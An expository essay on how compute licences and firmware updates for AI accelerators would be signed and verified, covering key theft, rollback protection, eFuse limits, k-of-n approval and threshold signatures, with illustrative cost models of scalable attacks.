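# Signing keys for compute licences and updates, and how well they can be protected against attacks that scale

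## Signed licences, signed updates and the keys behind them

A compute licence is a digitally signed message that allows one particular chip to do a stated amount of work. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have AI chips run only while they hold a valid licence, and accept new low-level software only from approved signers. The authoriser is the body that decides which chips may run and signs their licences. It could be a national regulator, the chip's maker or several governments acting together. Such a scheme depends on a few private keys, the secret numbers used to produce the signatures. A thief who copies one of these keys can issue licences for every chip that accepts its signatures. An attacker without a key can look for a way around the signature check and, if the method is cheap enough to repeat, unlock chips one after another.

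These chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer needs to train one system. Unlocking a dozen chips would therefore give an attacker only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for training on that scale.

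An accelerator contains firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Makers update it to fix faults or add functions. Licensing rules in firmware are attractive because an update can add them to chips that customers already own. However, an update with altered firmware can also remove them.

### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* produced σ for exactly that message, so changing even one digit of the message makes the check fail. Nobody else should be able to work out *sk* from *pk*, or to produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing millions of earlier signatures.

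This division suits a chip whose owner might want to cheat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes storing only the authoriser's public key on the chip, so an owner who scans the circuits finds no secret to extract. With symmetric cryptography, both sides would share one secret key that can forge messages as well as check them, so every chip would carry the means of forging its own licences. The public key must still be protected from overwriting, because an owner who replaced it with their own could sign any licence they liked. Petrie would therefore hardwire it into the circuit.

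Secure boot applies the same check to firmware. When the power comes on, a small fixed program, in the chip or in a companion chip, reads the firmware and starts it only if the maker's signature is valid. Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief, which describes a companion device that authenticates the firmware before the processor is allowed to boot.

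Secure boot alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware, because old firmware carries a genuine signature too. If version 7 introduces a licence check that version 6 lacked, an owner could avoid the check by going back to version 6. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only rises. Once the counter stands at 7, the chip refuses any lower version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this protection as critical to any firmware-based rules that change over time. But the counter rises only when the chip is updated, so, as Petrie points out, the owner of a chip last updated before a flawed release can go on exploiting that release indefinitely. If version 8 has a hole and the maker fixes it in version 9, an owner whose counter stands at 7 can still install version 8 and stay on it, unless something forces the update.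 A licence that expires could do so, if the authoriser refuses to renew it for chips with old firmware.

A licence is only data, so without a safeguard an owner could keep presenting the same one and never need another. One remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a long random number and sends it with its request, the authoriser signs a licence containing that number, and the chip rejects any licence with a different number, including those issued for earlier requests.

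For attestation, the chip makes a signature itself rather than verifying one made by others. The maker places a private device key inside each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. The chip can then sign a statement of its condition, such as which firmware it runs and where its rollback counter stands. An authoriser can verify remotely that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. The H100 offers a form of attestation, though *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether such features can robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip.

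### From export controls to licensed chips

Interest in licensing chips this way grew out of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed broad restrictions on exporting AI chips to China, and it tightened them a year later. The controls apply at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that after the sale neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds the chips. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

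With the October 2023 rules, the department also asked for proposals on hardware-based ways to limit the training of large, dangerous models. Chips with such hardware might be exempted from the controls. Two reports followed in January 2024. The first, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposed "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would check that the chip's firmware was valid and current and, where the rules required a licence, that its licence was current. The module would block the chip if either check failed.

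The second report came from RAND, an American research organisation, where Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described what they called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues break the scheme into licences that state an allowance of work, meters that count the work, and a throttling action for when the allowance runs out. A chip with an expired licence would fall back to 1% of its computing performance, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the RAND design. (The word "licence" is unlucky here. An export licence is a government's permission to ship goods, whereas a compute licence is a small file that the chip reads.)

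The designs in both reports use a permission that expires instead of a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for chips with built-in rules, treats an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a stop signal. If the owner disconnects a licensed chip from the network, the chip also stops receiving renewals and its licence expires.

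No accelerator on sale appears to enforce such a licence today. Many of the parts exist, and one commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version of offline licensing could, in the best case, reach AI chips within twelve months. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Nvidia has begun to require something weaker. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which is meant to prove where the chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Proof of location gives investigators evidence, but it does not make the chip wait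 for signed permission to run.

Much of the remaining work is hardening. CNAS warned in its first report that commercial versions of these features do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. Ansari cites a similar point from RAND, that Nvidia designed the H100's protections to guard customers sharing a cloud computer against one another. Under a licensing scheme, the threat is the chip's owner. No licensed accelerators are in use, so there is no record of attacks on them, and evidence on how well the keys would resist attack has to come from older systems built from the same parts.

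### Signing keys and device keys

These schemes use two kinds of private key, and stealing one is very different from stealing the other. The authoriser or the chip maker keeps a signing key outside the chips, preferably in a hardware security module, a hardened device that signs without releasing the key. A device key is stored inside a chip, and the person who has the chip may want to read the key out.

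Anyone who copies the authoriser's signing key can "generate unlimited valid licenses", as Petrie writes in the 2025 paper. A chip cannot distinguish these from the authoriser's own licences, because the same key signs both. The thief doesn't need to open a chip, or even own one, and can sell licences over the internet to chip owners. Petrie proposes limiting the damage by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and by giving different batches of chips different keys.

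Where firmware does the licence check, the maker's firmware-signing key is more dangerous than the authoriser's licence-signing key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware contains the authoriser's public key, and the maker's signature protects it there. A thief with the maker's key could sign firmware that has a different public key or no licence check, and would never need to forge a licence. Even if the authoriser guards its own key perfectly, the scheme is no safer than the maker's signing process. An attacker may not need to steal a key at all, since Petrie notes that an employee of the maker could introduce a back door into the firmware.

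An authoriser that discovers its signing key has been stolen can switch to a new one, but every chip then needs the new public key. An update can deliver it only to chips whose owners install the update, and an owner with a supply of forged licences has little reason to. If the old public key is hardwired into the silicon, no update can change it. If the authoriser loses every copy of the signing key, nobody can renew a licence, and each chip stops when its last licence runs out. Backups guard against that, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

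A stolen device key is much less useful if every chip has a different one, because the thief can impersonate only one chip. O'Gara and colleagues consider location checks, in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge, time its signed reply and infer from the delay how far away it can be. An owner who extracts the device key and loads it onto a second chip can move the first chip abroad and leave the second behind to answer the challenges. The chip abroad still needs licences, which the device key does not sign, but the false location may well persuade the authoriser to keep issuing them.

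The distinction between the two kinds of key weakens when devices share secrets. Makers often program one firmware-decryption key into a whole product family. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that extracting this key from a single device breaks the security of all of them. Giving each device its own key improves security but does not fully solve the problem, because chips of one family have the same layout. An attacker can learn on a practice chip where the key is and how to read it, then use that knowledge on the next chip, which still takes time at the bench but no longer requires months of research.

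### When an attack scales

In Petrie's 2024 analysis, the attacks that matter most are those that an attacker could apply to thousands of chips at low cost. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) applies a similar idea to web accounts. It defines scalable attacks as those that can extend to a large number of accounts, and contrasts them with targeted attacks, such as stealing people's devices, whose cost rises with each account attacked. For chips, an attack is scalable if an attacker who has developed it once can repeat it on thousands of them at low cost per chip.

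A small cost model shows where the line falls. The attacker spends a fixed sum *F* on developing the attack. Each locked chip costs *c* to obtain. Each attempt costs *m* in labour and equipment and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt ruins the chip. An unlocked chip is worth *v*. One success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and every attempt uses up *c* + *m*, so unlocking *N* chips pays when

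*N* (*v* − (*c* + *m*)/*p*) > *F*.

The term in brackets is the profit on each unlocked chip before development costs. If it is positive, unlocking enough chips will repay *F*, but if it is negative, each further chip adds to the loss.

The figures in the following table are invented. In this example, development costs $50 million, a locked chip sells for only $10,000 because it does not work, and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000.

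| Attack | Cost per attempt, *m* | Chance of success, *p* | Cost per unlocked chip | Profit per chip before *F* | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | about $0 | about 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2,500 chips |
| Electrical trick that works half the time | $1,000 | 0.5 | $22,000 | $8,000 | 6,250 chips |
| Physical edit of each chip | $25,000 | 1 | $35,000 | −$5,000 | never |

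The physical edit always works, but it would be unprofitable even if its development were free. The electrical trick's main drawback is that it destroys chips. If failed attempts left the chip intact, the cost per unlocked chip would fall to $12,000 and the attack would break even at about 2,800 chips. This is why there is interest in tamper-responding hardware, which erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects interference. At these prices, if at least two-thirds of attempts destroy the chip, even an attack with no running costs makes no profit.

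Real development costs vary widely. The security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky needed six months and $200,000 to extract the secrets from one model of Infineon security chip, according to *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019). With the invented prices above, and if the method then cost nothing to repeat, ten chips would repay that outlay. The main adversary Petrie (2025) considers is a clandestine project with $1 billion to spend. If it spent all of that, it would need 50,000 chips at $20,000 each to recover the money, which is half of the 100,000-chip cluster that a leading developer might use. Making an attack expensive to develop is therefore weak protection when the prize is that large, and it is better to make each chip expensive to open.

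The defender has no such choice once a signing key is stolen, because opening each additional chip costs the thief almost nothing. The defender can make keys harder to steal or reduce the number of chips that each one opens. In the invented example, using a separate key for every 2,000 chips would make a $50 million theft unprofitable, as long as the thief had to steal each key separately and couldn't take ten from the same safe.

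*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a review of published attacks on vehicle electronics, is good evidence that an attack needing physical access can still scale. All ten of the attacks it examines need such access, and two common scoring methods rate every one of them as very low risk for that reason. Yet in eight of the ten, the physical step yielded a secret or firmware common to a whole class of devices, or defeated a component on which other checks depended. An attacker has to do that work only once, so it belongs in the model's *F*, but the scoring methods treat it as though it were *m*.

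Ansari applies a similar distinction to governments. A state laboratory can edit a chip's circuits or probe its wiring, but Ansari judges it economically implausible to do so for thousands of chips. He worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread through an entire production run. He seems right about back doors, but whether editing is economically plausible depends on what a chip is worth to the state, which need not be its market price. If *v* in the invented example rises from $30,000 to $100,000, the $25,000 edit pays once the state edits at least 770 chips. Time may then be a tighter limit than money. A bench that edits one chip a day would need 27 years for 10,000 chips, the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent.

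*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes large-scale rule-breaking, which needs many compromised devices, from extracting a powerful AI model out of protected hardware, which may need only one. An attacker who wants the AI model could find it worthwhile to spend all of *F* on a single chip. The cost model given here applies instead to an attacker who wants large amounts of computing power.

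## A licence checked by a chip's firmware

CNAS (2024) thought operating licences would work best with a dedicated security module, which customers would get only by buying new chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest version that could run on chips already in use. In his design, the chipmaker adds the licence check to the firmware and relies on the product's existing security hardware to stop the owner from changing that firmware. He guessed that a chipmaker would need three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. He argued that the job is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware only has to allow or block the chip's operation, without telling one kind of work from another.

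### From start-up to halt

The licence is a small file with three entries: the identity of the chip it is for, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The authoriser signs all three entries. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip spends in use. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could count, such as arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory or energy consumed. Those would help an authoriser restrict certain kinds of work, but Petrie wanted only to switch chips on and off.

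His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

How long the licence lasts depends on the chip's clock speed, which varies in real chips. For the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 on a plug-in card, NVIDIA (2024) lists a base clock of 1,080 MHz and a boost clock of 1,785 MHz. The licence would last 10.7 days at the base clock and 6.5 days at the boost clock. Slowing the chip down makes the licence last longer but doesn't let the owner do more computation with it.

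Once secure boot has approved the firmware, the chip goes through these steps:

1. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the chip identity matches, the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance is reasonable (a negative number fails, for instance) and the signature matches the authoriser's public key, which is part of the firmware.
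2. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

In step 3, the chip marks the licence as used before crediting it, so an owner who cuts the power between the two actions loses the licence. If the chip credited the licence first, cutting the power at that point might leave it credited but not marked as used.

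A drawback of this simple design is that honest owners lose the unused part of their licence when the chip is switched off, because the meter loses its count. Keeping the count would take memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues sketch one solution, though it needs a capacitor, which a firmware update can't add. The chip saves its count about once an hour, and the capacitor holds enough charge to save the final value when the power fails.

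Licensing could require little paperwork. Owners would send the authoriser a list of chip identities, by email if need be, and the authoriser would sign a licence for each chip. This also works for a data centre with no internet connection, since someone can carry the files in. Petrie would let the chip maker distribute licences from its existing servers but not approve them, because a maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. Nobody has to keep the files secret in transit, because each licence works on only one chip and any alteration invalidates its signature.

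### Reused, shared and stockpiled licences

If licences did not name a specific chip, an owner could buy one licence and load it onto thousands of chips. To prevent this, each licence names a chip by an identity that the owner can read, to apply for the licence, but cannot change. A chip without such an identity could generate a random one and keep it in protected memory.

Reuse on the same chip is harder to prevent, because the chip has to keep a record of which licences it has already used. If this record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can erase the record and load the old licence again. Signing the record doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can copy the memory, signature included, while the licence is still unused and restore the copy afterwards. Petrie prefers to keep the record in the same kind of one-way counter that protects against old firmware.

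A third trick is to stockpile licences. The licence file has no expiry date, so an owner could collect licences while on good terms with the authoriser and use them after it stops issuing more. To prevent this, the authoriser can ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before signing a new one. Petrie rates this feature as only of medium importance, which seems too low for a scheme meant to halt chips in an emergency, because without it the authoriser can't be sure how long a chip will keep running after being refused new licences.

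All of these defences assume the chip runs the licensing firmware. Makers can install it and raise the rollback counter on new chips in the factory. For chips already sold, the owner has to install the update and raise the counter, and the authoriser then needs an attestation that includes the counter's value. Petrie is unsure whether existing attestations include it, but hopes the maker could add it. He suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Those incentives could work on large cloud companies, but smugglers have no warranty to lose, so chips diverted before the scheme began would probably stay outside it.

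### How one-way memory slows a cut-off

The one-way counter consists of eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. Each licence the chip accepts burns at least one fuse, so a chip with *n* spare fuses can record at most *n* licences in its lifetime, whatever encoding the firmware uses. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses, but he could not find out how many the H100 has.

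If a chip has 100 spare bits and must last five years (1,826 days), each licence has to cover about 18 days of continuous running. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of bits.

| Spare bits | Days each licence must last | Cycles per licence at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 18 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 268 | 6.8 | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,826 | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Petrie's example of 10¹⁵ cycles would need about 268 bits, and daily licences would need far more bits than he expected to find. A shorter working life reduces the number needed somewhat. Over the three years that O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI accelerators, 100 bits would be enough for licences of 11 days each.

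These are also the delays before a cut-off takes full effect. If the authoriser stops signing today, a chip that started an 18-day licence this morning has 18 days left. In a large data centre where chips started their licences on different days, about half would still be running after nine days. Petrie would like chips to hold several licences at once so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt work, but even one spare per chip would extend the longest delay to more than five weeks.

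Restarts make the shortage worse because each one discards a partly used licence. A chip that loses power once a month would use two 18-day licences a month and burn its last fuse after four years and two months. With weekly restarts, its fuses would last less than two years. The chip then could not record another licence, so it would have to stop working permanently or start accepting old ones.

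A delay of 18 days matters little for export controls, because a smuggled chip that stops working after three weeks is still a bad purchase. It could matter a great deal if the authoriser needs to stop a training run that it has just learned is dangerous, which is one of the uses Petrie has in mind.

Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no record of past licences. At each start-up the chip sends a request containing a fresh nonce, and the authoriser's signed reply permits a set number of operations. Because this uses up no fuses, the authoriser could make each permission as short as it liked, and if the chip keeps only one request open at a time, the owner can't stockpile replies. Petrie treats this as a fallback for chips without secure memory, because it makes the system more complex. For a fast cut-off it looks like the better design, provided the authoriser can answer at any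 hour, since a failure of its signing service would also stop law-abiding data centres.

### The authoriser's key and the maker's key

A thief can defeat this design with either the authoriser's key or the maker's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names licence forgery as a key risk of such schemes. A thief with the authoriser's key may not need to sign many licences. A licence for 10¹⁸ cycles would run a chip at 1.7 GHz for more than 18 years if the chip was never switched off. The firmware could refuse any licence longer than, say, 18 days, but the thief would then sign a hundred for each chip.

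If the thief signs altered firmware with the maker's key, rollback protection doesn't help, because the thief can give the firmware a version number higher than the counter's. The number of spare fuses no longer matters either, since the altered firmware has no licences to record.

The authoriser also has to use its signing key far more often than the maker uses its own. Supplying 100,000 chips with 18-day licences would mean signing about 5,500 licences a day, or 100,000 a day if the chips needed daily permission. Keeping that key in a vault and fetching it for each batch would be impractical. The maker needs its key only when it releases firmware, so it can lock the key away between releases.

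Locking the signing key away does not stop an insider from putting a back door into the firmware before the company signs it. Petrie's remedy is to have outside auditors and independent researchers attack the firmware before release, because the maker has reasons to develop it cheaply and to avoid annoying customers. He also suggests rewards for anyone who reports a flaw, possibly paid by the maker so that it has a stake in getting the design right. Such reviews are better at finding honest mistakes than at finding a back door carefully disguised as one.

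For the authoriser's key, Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence. That would protect the licences but leave the maker's signing process unchanged.

### What Nvidia documents about its chips

The design depends on firmware verification, rollback protection and memory that an owner cannot easily rewrite. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 has all three. A chip called the CEC, separate from the main processor (the GPU), checks the H100 NVL's firmware. NVIDIA lists rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation among the CEC's functions. Petrie inferred that the H100 has protected memory because rollback protection requires the hardware to store the lowest permitted version number. Key revocation allows a device to stop trusting a leaked firmware key, provided the owner does not block the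 revocation.

The GPU also checks its own firmware. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and of the following Blackwell generation run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. Nvidia says that each Blackwell GPU signs its attestations with a private device key, which is fused into the GPU during manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer.

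Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes a rollback rule for its HGX Hopper server boards. Once customers use Nvidia's security mode for confidential work with firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia does not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This may reflect a raised counter, but "not supported" could also mean only that Nvidia doesn't help customers who try.

Protection varies more among older chips. NVIDIA dates its firmware authentication to the V100, three generations before Hopper. It describes the V100's method as AES, a symmetric cipher, and if that is exact, each V100 contains a secret that could authenticate altered firmware. The two generations in between, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, a way of revoking old versions and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip electrically so that it skips or misreads a check. But some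 Ampere cards lack the companion CEC chip. NVIDIA began selling versions of the A100 80GB and five other cards without it when supplies ran short, according to its customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. The GPUs on those cards kept their built-in root of trust, the fixed starting point for firmware checks. An authoriser that wanted to license cards already sold would have to look up part numbers to learn what protection each card had.

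Outsiders can confirm little of this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* noted in 2024 that there were too few independent tests to show how secure the H100's protected mode was, and that tests of similar features in ordinary processors had found numerous potential vulnerabilities. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) still faced proprietary components and undocumented functions when they examined Nvidia's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

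### The owner as the attacker

Nvidia built these features for customers who rent GPUs and want to keep their data from the company that runs the data centre. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's threat list covers software attacks, attempts to load old software and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that taps the connection between GPU and computer, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This fits RAND's finding that the existing features do not protect the GPU from its owner. O'Gara and colleagues agree with that finding.

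A licensing scheme would need some of the same features to work differently. Nvidia's full confidential mode turns off the counters that measure a program's performance, because they could leak information about the customer's work, but a licence meter would have to keep counting in every mode. Confidential mode also disables a hardware debugging port, which a licensed chip would need closed at all times. The data-centre operator decides whether to switch the mode on. A customer who finds it off can take the data elsewhere, but an owner trying to evade a licence would have a reason to leave it off.

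Petrie accepts that his design is open to physical attack. He says tampering with the wires that feed the meter is difficult to prevent in general. Using several meters and comparing their readings would make such tampering more complicated, especially if a mismatch cancelled the rest of the licence. An attacker might also bypass the comparison between meter and allowance, or disable the halt. How well a chip could resist these attacks depends on details that chipmakers do not publish. Petrie's later hardware design addresses this weakness by spreading thousands of licence checks across the chip.

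He argues for going ahead anyway because such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He does not estimate the cost per chip, which would settle the matter. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low, but agree that it would be easy to introduce. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper, though smaller circuits and more layers of wiring make the right spot harder to find.

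They also mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The reports suggest that taking apart and rebuilding cards in large numbers is affordable when AI hardware is scarce. They don't show that anyone could break Petrie's design, because the workshops weren't defeating a licence check. But if an attack on the firmware check needed only the kind of skill used to rebuild cards, the barrier of cost and reliability would be much lower than Petrie hoped.

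## Updates that need several parties' approval

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker alone signs updates, so a dishonest employee or someone who stole the key could remove the licence check from every chip. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposal (flexHEG) would divide that power. It gives each accelerator a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-responding enclosure. The guarantee processor enforces the rules and accepts new ones only if enough approved parties have signed them. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), mentioned multilateral firmware with periodic renewal in a single line. Petrie and Aarne (2025) developed this into a procedure in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

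### Counting the signatures

The procedure requires at least *k* of *n* named parties to approve an update, a rule called k-of-n approval. The guarantee processor stores the names and public keys of all *n* parties. When an update arrives, the processor computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then goes through the attached signatures one at a time, skipping any from a party that is not on the list or that it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key, and counts the party if the signature is valid. The processor accepts the update when the count reaches *k*, and refuses it if the signatures run out first.

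If the chip accepted repeat signatures from the same party, one party could sign five times and be counted as five. The chip still needs rollback protection to keep out old versions.

Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole firmware might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. With seven parties, new firmware could need five signatures, and a new limit on the size of training runs could need four. The lower threshold is easier to reach with stolen keys, so it is safe only if no value in the permitted range would do much harm.

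An update can also change who approves later updates, or how many approvers must agree. The parties need this power to replace a lost key or admit a new member. But it lets five of the seven remove the other two, and a thief with five keys could replace the whole list with their own keys. Chips that installed the thief's update would then reject any correction signed by the rightful parties. Changes to the list therefore seem to need more signatures than ordinary updates. Requiring all seven would be too strict, because the parties could not then replace even one lost key.

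The companion study on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, predicts that major states will insist on a veto, so in its basic arrangement every approver must sign. Without a veto, the other states could approve a rule that slows down the type of chip one state mainly uses. If an update needs five of seven votes, a state must hold three votes to block it alone. (The study's formula, *n* − *k*, gives two, but the other five votes could then still pass the update.) The drawback of requiring unanimity is that the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules can be.

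### Seven keys, five needed

Suppose seven parties hold one key each, and updates need five signatures. Over some period, each key has a 5% chance of theft, independently of the others. The chance that a thief obtains at least five is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. The numbers 21 and 7 count the ways to choose which five or six keys the thief has. With a single key, the chance would be 5%.

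Now suppose instead that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their key. The parties can no longer sign once three keys are gone, because only four remain. The chance of that is

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4%. Loss is over 600 times as likely as theft here, and it is serious if chips need regular signatures to keep running. The following table shows how the two risks trade off as the threshold changes.

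| Signatures needed, of 7 | Thief can sign (chances per million) | Parties cannot sign (chances per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302,000 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 6 | 3,760 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 44,400 |
| 7 | 0.0008 | 302,000 |

The last row shows a problem for the treaty study's unanimity rule. The study discusses the risk that approvers refuse to sign, but with these figures there is also a 30% chance that one of them is unable to. Backup copies would reduce that chance but would raise the risk of theft.

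These figures assume that the keys fail independently, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose all seven parties keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module (HSM), and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw which exposes every key in it. Suppose also that other thefts are slightly rarer than before, so each key's total risk is still 5%. The chance that a thief obtains five keys is then about 1%, more than 1,600 times the earlier figure.

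Buying from several suppliers helps, but two suppliers are not enough. If four parties use one model and three use another, a flaw in the first gives a thief four keys, and the thief then has a 14% chance of getting at least one of the other three. If no more than two parties share a model, a thief who breaks one model still needs three of the other five keys and has about a 0.1% chance of getting them. The parties can also still sign after losing two keys at once, but not after losing three.

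The same attacker can also compromise several keys. An intelligence service with an even chance of stealing each key would get at least five of the seven 23% of the time, even if the HSMs had nothing in common. Seven offices under one government might hand over their keys on a single order.

### One signature from several key shares

The parties could also hold shares of one private key. No share reveals the key, but enough shareholders together can produce a single ordinary signature, called a threshold signature.

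Secret sharing can, for example, divide the secret number 6 among three people so that any two can recover it. A dealer picks a random multiplier from 0 to 10, say 3, and gives person *x* the remainder when 6 + 3*x* is divided by 11. The three shares are 9, 1 and 4. Nobody can learn anything about the secret from one share alone, because for every possible secret some multiplier would give that share. Persons 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 9 − 1 = 17, and then taking the remainder after division by 11, which is 6.

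They can sign without recovering the private key. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the signer computes *s* = *r* + *c* × *sk*, where *sk* is the private key, *r* is a fresh random number, and *c* depends on the message. Person 1 can compute *c* × 2 × 9, person 2 can compute −*c* × 1, and each adds a random number of their own. The sum is a valid signature for the key 6, which neither of them has seen. FROST is a method for making Schnorr signatures from shares in this way, with extra steps to stop participants from cheating.

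FROST is among the methods under study at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, require that the standard verification procedure accept any signature made from shares. A chip therefore needs no new code to check one. The two approaches ask different things of it:

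| | Five separate signatures | One signature from shares |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys on the chip | seven | one |
| Checks per update | five | one |
| Record of who signed | in the update | not in the signature |
| Replacing a party | an update to every chip | new shares, with no change to chips |
| Different thresholds | a rule in the firmware | a separate key for each threshold |

Key shares could therefore suit chips already in use, whose secure boot expects one signature from the maker. The maker could divide its existing key among several parties without altering the chips, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the whole key. The parties can avoid this problem by generating the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. However, that produces a new public key, which chips already sold would not have.

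Replacing shares has a similar weakness. If a share leaks, the parties can issue new shares of the same key and destroy the old ones, a kind of recovery that Brandão and Peralta ask proposers to discuss. However, the public key stays the same, so five former holders who secretly keep their old shares can still sign. With separate signatures, an update can remove a party's key, and every chip that installs the update then stops accepting that party's signature.

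Signing with shares also requires the parties to cooperate during the computation. The NIST call allows methods that let a malicious participant halt the signing, as long as availability is not critical. Because availability is critical for licences that expire, the parties would want a method that identifies the culprit, so the others can restart without them. Separate signatures avoid the problem, since each party signs alone and a hostile one can only withhold its own signature.

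Parties that all run the same signing software could also all fail at once because of a flaw in it. The company io.finnet disclosed four high-severity flaws in software for threshold signatures, after the security firm Kudelski Security audited one of its projects, so that other projects could fix their own systems.

The technology is still some way from being standardised. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals, covering encryption and other tasks as well as signing, but had not confirmed a deadline for full submissions. Three of the proposals would produce ML-DSA signatures from shares. ML-DSA is a standard designed to resist quantum attacks, as Petrie and Aarne want update signatures to do. For a chip designed now, separate signatures look like the safer choice, because they need only ordinary signing and a short program to count them.

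### Forcing owners to update

An approved update still has to be installed on each chip. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough if a chip only has to attest which rules it follows.

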